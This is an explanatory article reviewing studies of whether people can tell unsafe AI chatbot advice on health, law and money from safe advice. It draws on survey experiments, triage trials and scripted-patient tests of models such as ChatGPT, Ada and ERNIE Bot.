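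The age of the model also affects the result. GPT-4o's figure of 13.5 per cent in 2024 was about four times ChatGPT-5.5's 3.3 per cent in 2026. But the questions, graders and definitions all changed between the two studies, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to better models.

### What newer models do better

Progress is clearest when old and new models are given the same case. In one NOHARM case, a patient whose skin cancer had spread had a severe reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug, and the doctor asked whether treatment could continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, recommended continuing cautiously, with extra medicines to prevent another reaction. The newer GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose, contacting the cancer specialist and referring the patient urgently to an allergist. The grading program found no errors in GPT-5.5's answer. A single case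 can't show how much models have improved in general. Both answers are well organised, and a patient would have had little reason to prefer one over the other.

Current models are also good at routine questions. ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers to 48 of the 50 low-risk lung questions. General-purpose models did better on NOHARM when Wu and colleagues instructed them to give complete recommendations, which suggests that some omissions come from how models answer by default and not from gaps in their knowledge. The clinical tools did worse with the same instruction, possibly because their makers had already given them more carefully designed instructions.

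Newer models still have trouble with irrelevant details. Every model performed worse on the NOHARM variants, which changed only details that didn't matter to the advice. Performance fell less for the clinical tools than for the general-purpose models, the ones most people consult at home.

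## Whether users can tell that an answer is unsafe

The woman with the calf pain has a polished answer that recommends stretches and never mentions blood clots. She would notice the problem only if she already knew that a clot can feel like a cramp, which is what she needed the chatbot to tell her. A doctor would notice the omission immediately, because doctors know what an answer about calf pain should include.

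She can judge the answer only by what she sees. It is fluent and long enough to seem thorough, and it states without hedging how many seconds to hold the stretch. It also seems to fit her, because it mentions running and new shoes. These cues are useful when a person gives advice, because writing clearly about calf injuries takes effort and some knowledge, and people who are unsure often sound unsure. They are much less useful with a language model, which writes clearly about almost anything, whether it is right or wrong. Personal fit is an especially poor guide because it depends on which details she provided. She mentioned her shoes but not her flight, so the answer doesn't warn her about clots, and nothing in it shows her that the warning is missing.

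### Fifteen answers about five complaints

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) tested whether laypeople can spot bad medical advice by showing 115 adults, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a chatbot. The exchanges covered five complaints, each with two accurate answers and one inaccurate one. An AI tool wrote all the exchanges and was asked to vary the answers' accuracy, whether they sounded confident or tentative, and whether they carried a disclaimer such as "I am an AI and cannot diagnose". Participants used a seven-point scale to say whether they thought the advice was accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident, whether they would follow the advice and whether they would seek a second opinion.

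The table shows how many participants agreed that each answer was accurate.

| Complaint | The two accurate answers | The inaccurate answer | Tone of the inaccurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | 80.0% and 69.6% | 35.7% | Tentative |
| Chest pain | 79.1% and 87.0% | 27.0% | Tentative |
| Rash | 65.2% and 86.1% | 21.7% | Confident |
| Child with high fever | 74.8% and 61.7% | 17.4% | Confident |
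| Heartburn | 73.0% and 75.7% | 11.3% | Confident |

The participants, who were laypeople, could often tell good advice from bad. Accurate answers convinced 62 to 87 per cent of them, and inaccurate answers 11 to 36 per cent. Their average willingness to follow the advice was 4.3 to 5.9 out of 7 for accurate answers and 2.4 to 3.8 for inaccurate ones. But every inaccurate answer convinced some participants and left others undecided. Only 42 per cent rejected the inaccurate answer about chest pain.

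Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people detect false reassurance more easily when they know a complaint can be dangerous, as with chest pain, than when it is ambiguous, as with heartburn. Their results don't fit this well, since participants were best at spotting the bad answer about heartburn and second worst at spotting the one about chest pain. The wording may matter more. The advice on heartburn was to ignore it because "Heartburn is never dangerous", and many adults would doubt any advice that contains the word "never". The headache answer was more tentative: "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration. Try resting and drinking more water." Both tentative wrong answers convinced more people than any of the three confident ones. A little hedging might make bad advice more believable, though five answers on five different topics can't establish that.

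Tone had little effect on how confident the chatbot seemed. Participants rated its confidence at about 4.0 out of 7 for the three wrong answers that were worded confidently, lower than for any of the five accurate answers that were worded tentatively (4.9 to 5.7). They may have been rating how much they believed the answer rather than how the chatbot phrased it.

Results for disclaimers were mixed. The share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50 to 89 per cent among answers with a disclaimer, and also varied widely among those without one. The 89 per cent was for the bad heartburn answer, the only inaccurate answer with a disclaimer, and its advice gave participants a better reason to be wary than the disclaimer did. The wording of the disclaimers also varied, so the study can't separate their effect from that of the advice.

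Trust wasn't clearly related to age, gender, previous use of chatbots for medical advice or confidence in understanding health information. Knowledge could still affect trust, though. About 95 per cent of participants rated themselves at least somewhat confident, so there were few less confident people to compare them with, and the survey had no question about education.

The study has several other weaknesses. Denecke and Gabarron decided themselves which answers were accurate, and no clinician checked their decisions. Participants all saw the exchanges in the same order, so they may have improved with practice or grown tired. They could also compare three answers to the same complaint, whereas someone at home usually sees one. Finally, they reported what they would do about an imaginary problem, and someone with a real headache who hopes it is nothing might find "probably just eye strain"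 more convincing.

### How many unsafe answers get through

One answer about a headache with disturbed vision advised the user to rest and drink water. These symptoms are often caused by a migraine, but they can also be a sign of a stroke, so this advice could be dangerous. Of the participants, 35.7 per cent accepted it, while 80.0 per cent accepted one of the accurate answers.

Two things affect these percentages: how well people can tell the answers apart, and how ready they are to accept advice of any kind. A very trusting person might accept both answers and a very suspicious one neither, and neither of them would be any good at telling the difference. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

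d′ = z(share of accurate answers accepted) − z(share of inaccurate answers accepted)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50 per cent, positive above that and negative below it. For the headache answers,

d′ = z(0.800) − z(0.357) ≈ 0.84 − (−0.37) ≈ 1.2.

A d′ of 0 means that people accept good and bad answers equally often. Someone who accepted 95 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad ones would score about 3.3. A score of 1.2 is well above guessing but far from reliable. The score also varies with the pair of answers compared, falling to about 0.9 with the other accurate headache answer and rising to between 1.8 and 1.9 for heartburn. Researchers usually calculate d′ from many judgements by each person, but these figures describe how the group responded to particular answers, not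 any one participant's skill.

Suppose people receive 1,000 answers, 100 of which are unsafe, and they accept safe and unsafe answers at the same rates as in the headache example.

| | Accepted | Not accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Unsafe answers | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| All answers | 756 | 244 | 1,000 |

Users accepted 756 answers, of which 36, or about 5 per cent, were unsafe. Their judgement roughly halved the proportion of unsafe answers, from 10 per cent to 5, but about three-quarters of the answers they didn't accept were safe.

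The 5 per cent figure depends heavily on how often the chatbot is wrong. ChatGPT-5.5 made major safety errors in 3.3 per cent of its answers to the lung questions. At that rate, about 1.5 per cent of accepted answers would be unsafe, even if users were no better at judging them. But a user who received an unsafe answer would still have a 36 per cent chance of accepting it in this example.

### Why a study at MIT found less ability

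*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reached a gloomier conclusion. The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, a much older OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians then judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), and the researchers sorted the answers into high and low accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 people each judged ten answers, without knowing who had written them. The ten were drawn at random from a set of 90: 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy answers by GPT-3 and 30 low-accuracy answers by GPT-3.

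Participants judged 95 per cent of the high-accuracy answers valid, 87 per cent of the low-accuracy answers and 81 per cent of the doctors' answers. The first two figures give a d′ of about 0.5. If one answer in ten were of low accuracy, about 9 per cent of the answers participants accepted would be too, so their judgement would barely reduce the share of low-accuracy answers.

The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers more than doctors' answers, but trusted low-accuracy ones only about as much as doctors'. They also said they would follow all three kinds about equally often. This is still worrying, because people should trust and follow low-accuracy answers less than doctors' answers.

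The doctors' answers may have fared worse partly because of how they were written. Participants rated the AI's answers easier to understand, at about 4.5 out of 5 compared with 4.0 for the doctors'. In one of the printed examples, an American football player asks how to tape his fingers to prevent injuries. The doctor warns that tape can roll up into a tight ring and cut off the circulation, but the reply is full of typing errors. GPT-3's reply has no such warning but is tidily written, so someone who judged by the writing would choose it.

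The two studies probably disagree mainly because they used different kinds of bad answers. "Heartburn is never dangerous" is a blunt mistake, but the MIT study counted an answer as low accuracy even if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". Many of these answers may have been vague, incomplete or only partly wrong, and some may have been acceptable. The physicians seem to have known that an AI had written them, which may have lowered their ratings. In a follow-up experiment, physicians rated AI answers lower than doctors' answers only when they knew which were which.

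The questions differed too. Most adults know something about heartburn and fever, but few know whether lung reduction surgery cures air trapped under the skin, one of the HealthTap questions. Participants in the MIT study also saw only one answer to each question, so they could not compare answers.

The form of the question explains less. The MIT participants had to say yes or no, while those in the other study could stay neutral. If everyone who was neutral about the headache answers had accepted them, acceptance would have risen to 90 per cent for the accurate answer and 58 per cent for the inaccurate one, but d′ would still be about 1.1. A forced choice can therefore make people look more trusting without making them much worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

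Current models rarely make mistakes as blatant as the one about heartburn, and most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. The lower figure therefore probably better reflects how people would judge a modern chatbot's mistakes, even though it comes from the older model. Neither study tested omissions separately from false statements, and an answer like the one about calf stretches, in which every statement is true, might be harder to judge than anything in either study.

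### Length and stated confidence

It is easier to find out which features of an answer sway people when researchers change one feature at a time. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this with 301 people in the United States in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read a model's answer to a difficult multiple-choice question, along with its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions covered general trivia and subjects such as physics and history. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now superseded.

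Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from the probability each model gave to its answer. Chatbot users don't normally see this number. The researchers then measured how well each set of estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.50 and perfect judgement 1.00.

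| Model | People reading its explanations | The model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.78 |

People did only slightly better than guessing, although the models contained useful information about their own mistakes that their explanations didn't convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. For comparison, if judgements follow a bell curve, the d′ of 1.2 for the headache answers is equivalent to about 0.80 on this scale, and the d′ of 0.5 in the MIT study is equivalent to about 0.64.

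A second experiment varied the length of the explanation and the confidence it expressed. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and a statement such as "I am not sure". People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the briefest version. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version, too small a difference to be meaningful.

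In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, people trusted an answer much less when it was worded as "not sure", and somewhat less when it was worded as "somewhat sure". Two differences between the studies may explain why tone mattered little in the survey on medical advice. A "probably" in the middle of a sentence is easier to miss than a plain statement like "I am not sure the answer is B". Steyvers and colleagues also gave different people the same question and answer with different wording, so the content couldn't hide the effect of the wording as it could in the medical survey.

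Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50 per cent were no better at judging the answers than those who rated it lower. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves after seeing the model's. They chose the same one 82 per cent of the time, although the models were wrong on about half the questions. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the model, which was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Distrusting an answer is more useful in health, where a person can call a doctor without knowing the right answer.

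### Answers that look finished

The effect of length raises the question of whether people stop questioning an answer once it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) offers some evidence from real use. The company, which makes Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations with several exchanges from one week in January 2026. It used a model to check each one for 11 behaviours the company considers signs of skilful use, such as stating a goal or questioning the AI's reasoning.

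In about one in eight conversations, Claude produced what the company calls an artifact, such as a piece of code, a document or an interactive tool. The table compares these conversations with the rest.

| What the user did | Difference when Claude made an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
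| Questioned the AI's reasoning | −3.1 points |

When the chatbot's output looked finished, users put more effort into their instructions but less into checking the result. They may have checked less because finished-looking work seems not to need it. But Anthropic points out that people may test code by running it or show a document to a colleague, and neither would appear in the chat. Facts may also matter less when someone is designing a web page. Because the comparison involves different tasks and different people, it can't show that the polished look caused users to check less.

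It also applies only loosely to health advice. A paragraph about calf stretches isn't an artifact that the woman can run to see whether it works. If she tries the stretches and they ease the pain for an hour, she may wrongly take that as proof that she had a cramp.

In the same data, users who built on earlier replies were four times as likely to point out missing context as those who didn't. This could mean that longer conversations give people more chances to notice a gap, or that careful people have longer conversations. But even a long conversation about the woman's exercise plan might never bring up the flight.

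### Legal and financial advice

The same difficulty arises in law. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) collected 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, based on ones people had asked online. Specialist lawyers and GPT-4o each wrote a short answer to every question. In two experiments, people who didn't know who had written the advice rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on it.

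Participants preferred the model's advice to the lawyers' in both experiments, by 7.23 to 6.74 in the first and 7.08 to 6.82 in the second. The preference disappeared in another group that knew the source, mainly because that group rated the lawyers' advice higher (7.30). In a third experiment, people tried to identify the source and did a little better than chance, scoring 0.59 on a scale from 0.50 to 1.00. This score measures how well they recognised who wrote the advice, which is a separate skill from recognising whether it is right.

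The lawyers' answers were longer than the model's, averaging 170 words against 124, so length can't explain the preference. The model's answers used more complex language, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality, though they didn't test this. Lawyers also tend to give both sides of an argument, which may sound less decisive.

The researchers didn't check whether the advice was correct, so the preference isn't necessarily a mistake. In one example, a householder says the council has rejected a coloured metal fence and insists on plain timber. GPT-4o accepts that the council can do this and advises complying. The lawyer says a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, a householder who followed the model's advice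 might give up a fence they were entitled to build. Both answers cite the Town and Country Planning Act or an order with a similar name, so the citations don't help a layperson choose between them.

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) compared people's opinion of investment advice with the quality of their decisions. Students and others at a university played investors with particular needs, such as a cautious person who wants regular income. Each participant told a chatbot about those needs, discussed four companies with it and ranked the companies' shares by attractiveness. The chatbot ran on a small version of Llama 3.1. A financial expert had already scored how well each company suited each type of investor.

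The researchers measured how closely each participant's ranking matched the expert's. On their scale, 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Chatbot | Match with the expert | Willingness to use it again, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the investor's stated needs | 0.11 | 5.3 |
| Used the stated needs | 0.31 | 5.5 |
| Used them, with a conscientious manner | 0.26 | 4.9 |
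| Used them, with an outgoing manner | 0.12 | 5.5 |

Participants in the first pair of conditions didn't notice the personalisation. They rated the chatbot's understanding of their needs 5.8 out of 7 when it had ignored those needs and 5.7 when it had used them. This is direct evidence that advice can seem to fit a person when it doesn't. When the chatbot had misunderstood at least half of what the investor wanted, the match with the expert fell to −0.23, so on average participants leaned towards the wrong shares.

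In the second pair, participants were more willing to use the outgoing chatbot, although their rankings were further from the expert's. Takayanagi and colleagues call this worrying, and it suggests that a friendly manner can hide poor advice. But only about 30 people took part in each comparison, and the difference in ranking quality could be due to chance. The participants were also investing imaginary money for an imaginary person. The stronger finding is that people were about equally satisfied with chatbots that gave them quite different amounts of help.

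### Measuring trust and calibration

To compare results like these, researchers need a common way to measure trust. Many have made up a single question of their own. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, developed a questionnaire about one particular piece of advice. Its ten statements are divided equally between trust and distrust, and people rate their agreement from 1 to 5. Some statements are about what people think will happen and others about how they feel. The short version has four:

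| | Thoughts | Feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | "I believe the AI's advice will help me make good health decisions." | "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice." |
| Distrust | "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks." | "I feel tense about taking the AI's advice into account." |

Trust and distrust get separate scores because someone can feel both at once. The woman might expect the stretches to help and still feel uneasy about asking a chatbot. But the two scores usually moved in opposite directions.

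Kopka and colleagues developed a trust questionnaire by starting with 60 statements written by GPT-4.1 and narrowing them down with statistical methods and the opinions of ten experts. They then tested it on 385 people in Britain. Each person read a vignette about symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and looking after the problem at home. They then read advice from o3, an OpenAI model, and chose again. Among the 146 people whose first choice differed from the advice, trust had a correlation of 0.35 with switching to follow it, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When trust was measured with an older questionnaire about automated systems in general, the correlation was 0.24. Trust as measured by the new questionnaire is thus modestly related to what people do, and much of the decision depends on other things.

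A high score doesn't show that the trust is deserved. The woman could strongly agree with every statement about trust after reading her unsafe answer. Calibration is the match between how much people trust answers and how often such answers are right, so measuring it also requires data on the answers' accuracy. Researchers would have to give people both safe and unsafe answers and see whether trust scores were lower for the unsafe ones. The questionnaire would suit such a study well, but measuring calibration wasn't its authors' aim.

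For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 people in China who had used AI to interpret symptoms, then surveyed another 546. They measured "calibrated illness appraisal" by self-report, asking people whether AI helped them judge the seriousness of their symptoms more reasonably, worry less about minor ones and recognise when they needed a doctor. The average score was 3.8 out of 5. People who thought more highly of the AI's explanations also gave themselves higher scores for calibration.

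Nobody checked these judgements against a diagnosis, so the scores show how well people felt they had judged their symptoms. Someone a chatbot had wrongly reassured could score as high as someone it had rightly reassured. One participant said, "After asking AI, I felt calmer." Feeling calmer is good for someone who worries about every headache, but bad for the woman with the clot. Other participants said AI had persuaded them to see a doctor about something they would otherwise have ignored. Those accounts are encouraging, but people whom a chatbot wrongly reassured may not know it, and so can't describe it in an interview.

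Participants often checked the chatbot's answers with a doctor, and felt surer of both when the two agreed. In one case where they disagreed, the chatbot suggested that a participant's radiating pain might be shingles, a viral infection of the nerves that usually causes a rash. The participant had no rash, so the doctor recommended a breast examination instead. The examination found nothing wrong, and a second doctor confirmed that shingles can cause that kind of pain. The participant then trusted the first doctor less. The chatbot's suggestion turned out to be reasonable, but the participant could only find that out by having the examination and seeing another doctor.

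## How well people decide with a chatbot

The woman with the calf pain might believe the answer about stretches and still call a doctor because the pain frightens her, or she might doubt it and do nothing. Her health depends on what she decides to do. To find out whether a chatbot improves such decisions, researchers need to measure, on the same problems, how often the model is right alone, how often people are right alone, and how often people are right after using the model. The chatbot helps if people do better with it than without it. Even a model that is right 90 per cent of the time could fail to help if people ignore it or if it is right only about things they already knew.

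Most studies of this kind measure triage, usually with three options: get emergency care, see a doctor, or manage the problem at home.

### The model alone and the person alone

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of triage decisions. Most tested symptom checkers, apps that ask users about their symptoms and recommend a level of care. A few tested language models or laypeople. The first row below gives the range of results, and the others give averages.

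| Correct decisions | Language models | Laypeople | Symptom checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 57.8–76.0% | 47.3–62.4% | 11.5–90.0% |
| Emergencies | 66.7% | 67.9% | 74.5% |
| Ordinary doctor's appointment | 94.1% | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| Manageable at home | 10.8% | 35.6% | 42.1% |

Language models did somewhat better than laypeople overall because they were very good at recognising cases that needed an ordinary appointment. They were no better at recognising emergencies, and much worse at recognising problems that people could manage at home. The comparison is rough because the columns draw on different studies, most of which used invented, clear-cut cases. These studies most often tested GPT-4, a model from 2023.

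*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) compared 22 versions, up to GPT-5.2. It used 45 descriptions that real people had posted online when deciding whether to seek care, and gave each description to each version ten times. The most accurate version, o1-mini, was right 74 per cent of the time, and newer versions did no better overall than older ones. GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on was right only 52 per cent of the time. It got 217 of its 450 answers wrong, and in 216 of those it recommended more urgent care than the case required. At most 130 of these 216 errors could have involved the 13 problems that people could manage at home, so it must have recommended emergency care in at least 86 of its 300 answers about problems for an ordinary appointment.

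These scores depend heavily on the mix of cases. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, while 30 called for an ordinary appointment. Recommending an ordinary appointment in every case would have scored 67 per cent and missed both emergencies. Every version except GPT-5 recognised both emergencies every time, but two cases are too few to be reassuring. Among the 50 lung emergencies that Xiao and colleagues tested, the newer ChatGPT-5.5 rated four as less urgent than they were.

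With this mix, even a dangerous way of choosing answers can raise the score. When Kopka and colleagues kept only the least urgent of a model's ten answers to each case, accuracy rose by an average of 4 percentage points. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports their warning that users should not try this because they could miss a real emergency.

### Six hundred people with a finished answer

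To find out what happens when people read the advice, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, ran a randomised trial with 600 adults in Germany, none of them medical professionals. Each participant read one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants imagined that they or someone close to them had the symptoms, and chose a level of care. They then saw advice about the case from either ChatGPT or Ada, one of the best symptom checkers in earlier tests, and chose again. There were 301 people in the Ada group and 299 in the ChatGPT group. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 209, but its table and the total of 600 show that this is a slip.)

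Participants received advice generated beforehand instead of chatting with the tools themselves. The researchers had pasted each complete description into ChatGPT and asked how urgent the problem was and whether to see a doctor. For Ada, three people had entered the symptoms separately, and the researchers used the result that most of them got. Participants therefore couldn't leave out a detail or ask an unhelpful follow-up, so if their decisions didn't improve, the cause had to be the advice itself or what they did with it.

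Ada raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent. In the ChatGPT group, the share was 54.8 per cent before the advice and 54.2 per cent after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Ada alone was right in 19 of the 27 cases (70 per cent), so the people who used it ended up closer to the app's accuracy than to their own accuracy before the advice.

The paper also gives percentages for each level of urgency, which work out to these numbers of correct decisions:

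| Right level of care | Ada: before | Ada: after | ChatGPT: before | ChatGPT: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 14 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 15 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Doctor's appointment | 130 of 157 | 131 of 157 | 129 of 154 | 132 of 154 |
| Home | 16 of 122 | 45 of 122 | 20 of 123 | 10 of 123 |
| All | 160 of 301 | 194 of 301 | 164 of 299 | 162 of 299 |

Ada's benefit came almost entirely from problems that people could manage at home. ChatGPT halved the number of correct decisions on those problems, but this was roughly offset by eight more correct decisions in the other two rows, five of them about emergencies. In both groups, the improvement on emergencies was too small to rule out chance.

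ChatGPT influenced people's choices even though their accuracy stayed the same. After reading its answer, 39 people chose more urgent care and 11 chose less. With Ada, 32 chose more urgent care and 48 chose less. A simple accuracy score doesn't show these shifts because it counts an unnecessary appointment as heavily as a missed emergency.

Most people didn't change their choice (73 per cent in the Ada group and 83 per cent in the ChatGPT group). Often they had no reason to, because they had already chosen a doctor in more than four-fifths of the cases that needed an appointment before they saw any advice. According to HealthCapital, Marvin Kopka similarly argues that a system that mostly tells people to see a doctor has little effect on their decisions.

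It is less clear how often people rejected good advice. According to the paper, 63 of 170 people who were wrong at first switched to the right choice after correct advice from Ada. But only 141 people in that group had been wrong at first, so those counts can't be correct.

The trial took place in March 2024, so its result may not hold for current models. Participants also had no symptoms of their own, and the survey took about four minutes, so people with a real problem might respond differently.

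### Why people kept or changed their minds

Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people, who thought aloud while using ChatGPT or Ada themselves. People who felt sure what was wrong tended to decide without help. One thought the swelling in their case was water retention and said they wouldn't have consulted the internet or an AI about it. The woman with the calf pain is just as sure, so she asks the chatbot only about stretches.

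Participants readily accepted advice that matched their experience. One was willing to follow self-care suggestions because similar measures had helped before. Relying on experience this way is usually sensible, but a clot can feel like a cramp someone has had many times.

Advice that clashed with people's own views often pushed them towards more urgent care, even when it didn't convince them. One participant had been fairly sure a problem wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possible diagnoses first. The participant still thought those diagnoses could be ruled out, but felt confused. Another, faced with many possible causes, wanted to see a doctor as soon as possible "before I go crazy". Such reactions may explain why fewer people in the trial chose to stay at home after reading ChatGPT's answers.

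Ada gave numbers with its suggestions, for example that 4 in 100 people with such symptoms had a particular fracture. Participants found this helpful, and one chose the most likely cause. That rule would lead most people with a sore calf to the right decision. It would fail the woman, because a clot is far more dangerous than a cramp, though less likely.

Participants also trusted replies that referred to details they had given, such as how long a lump had been there, and dismissed replies that seemed generic. Some trusted Ada more because it was an approved medical device. The interviewees came from among the researchers' family, friends and acquaintances, and 17 of the 24 had a degree, so other people might react differently.

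In Yun and Bickmore's survey, 30 of the 63 people who had used a chatbot for their own problems said they had followed its advice, and 12 said they had cross-checked it, so at least 18 followed advice they hadn't checked. But the advice didn't necessarily change their minds, since some may have already planned to do the same thing, as most participants in the German trial had.

Of the 132 survey participants who checked information from the internet, only 40 asked a health professional, which was the most common way to check. Only 5 of 214 had used an AI tool to check something they found through a search engine or health website.

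### When people ask the questions themselves

Chatbots can clearly improve people's answers in some subjects. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a popular test of language models. They gave the questions to models alone, to people alone and to people using a chatbot running on either GPT-4o or a small version of Llama 3.1. Participants could write to the chatbot however they liked and earned ten cents for each correct answer.

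Some participants answered each question by themselves before they tried it again with the chatbot. With its help they corrected 54 per cent of their wrong answers and spoiled 10 per cent of their right ones. If *p* is the share of questions they get right alone, the share they get right with the chatbot is

0.90*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*).

People who start at 50 per cent would reach 72 per cent. Those who start at 84 per cent would gain nothing, because they would spoil as many answers as they correct. The rates at which people correct and spoil answers surely vary with the person and the difficulty of the question, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they show how the same chatbot can help people who know little about a subject and harm those who already know it well.

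A model's own score was a poor guide to how well people did with it. GPT-4o by itself beat Llama by an average of 25 percentage points, but its lead shrank to 9 points when people used the models, or to 5 if they had first answered without a model. Only 34 per cent of conversations resembled the original test, with the user entering the question almost word for word, the model answering it and the user submitting that answer.

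Chang and colleagues examined questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but that people using it got wrong. In more than 300 such conversations, the model gave the right answer in only 36 per cent, a wrong answer in 21 per cent and no clear answer in 43 per cent. Users had often asked a related but different question, or left out information the model needed. Most of these failures therefore happened before the user had a correct answer to accept or reject. In the German trial, the researchers asked the questions themselves, so this kind of failure could not happen.

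Users also sometimes reached the right answer to questions that the model almost always got wrong on its own. In nearly half of these conversations, the model had given the right answer, presumably because of the user's wording. Another model classified the conversations, so the shares may be slightly off.

These results may not carry over to health questions. Unlike patients, participants had the complete question on the screen, and every question had one right answer among the options. Sayres and colleagues describe a medical study in which models were highly accurate when given written scenarios. In that study, laypeople who acted out the same scenarios with those models identified conditions less than half as well as the models did alone, and no better than people without a model.

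*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a much larger trial of health decisions, had 6,360 participants, according to its registration. Each read one of 48 vignettes, listed up to three possible causes and chose a level of care, then answered again after using either a search engine or the Chinese language model DeepSeek. The researchers also gave the vignettes to four models alone and to 33 experienced doctors, so they can compare participants, models and doctors on the same cases. Huazhong University of Science and Technology completed the trial in July 2025, but the registration includes no results.

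The design has a clear advantage over the German trial because its four levels of care separate seeing a doctor within a day from seeing one within a week, which matters a great deal for a possible clot. But a search engine may be easy to outperform. Sayres and colleagues cite earlier research in which only a small fraction of people changed their diagnosis or triage decision after searching the web.

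The rules for excluding participants could also distort the comparison. The researchers excluded people who finished in under three minutes with the search engine, or under six minutes with DeepSeek. Chatting may take longer, but if people who rush also make worse decisions, the stricter cutoff would make DeepSeek's results look better.

A smaller trial, with a planned 220 participants, was scheduled to run from July 2026 to July 2027. According to Tundra Space, a website that lists clinical trials, it compares an ordinary chatbot with one that asks about the user's medical history and then presents its conclusions in a standard format. The second chatbot runs on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already replaced several times when the trial began, so the trial will provide little evidence about the models people now use.

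### Why tests without people can mislead

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most tests of chatbots replace the user with something else.

| Test | Who supplies the facts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question or vignette | The researcher, usually all at once | The conversation, and the user's decision |
| Scripted patient | A trained person, when the model asks | Forgetting and misunderstanding, and the user's decision |
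| Simulated user | A program, which usually has the full case | Much of the vagueness and impatience of real people |
| Real user with an invented problem | The participant, from a written case | Real symptoms, fear, cost and consequences |
| Real user with their own problem | The user, from memory | Often, a reliable record of the right answer |

A study of ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, shows how scripted patients can reveal problems that an exam misses. In *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained two healthy people to play patients with either asthma or unstable angina, a dangerous form of chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart. The patients opened with one complaint and gave fixed answers to the chatbot's questions. They held 384 consultations with ERNIE Bot. The researchers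 later ran 40 consultations with primary care doctors in one Chinese city, 40 with ChatGPT-4o and 40 with DeepSeek R1.

| Result | Doctors | ERNIE Bot | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential checklist items completed | 37.1% | 20.3% | 53.3% | 64.6% |
| Correct diagnosis | 25.0% | 77.3% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Correct medicine | 10.0% | 94.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Unnecessary test | 35.0% | 91.9% | 92.5% | 100% |
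| Inappropriate or harmful medicine | 20.0% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Medicines per consultation | 0.65 | 4.09 | 5.50 | 5.92 |

The chatbots would have done far better than the doctors on an exam about these two diseases. But they also recommended many more medicines, so they had more chances to include the right one and also a harmful one. When the researchers counted only ERNIE Bot's first diagnosis, its accuracy fell from 77.3 to 55.5 per cent, still well above the doctors' 25 per cent. A patient at home would have to choose from a list of four to six medicines without knowing which to avoid. The scripted patients never had to make that choice, so we can't tell from the study how often people would choose badly.

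ERNIE Bot also recommended more medicines to patients who described themselves as wealthier than to poorer patients with the same illnesses, an average of 4.45 compared with 3.73. An exam question that leaves out the patient's income can't reveal this difference.

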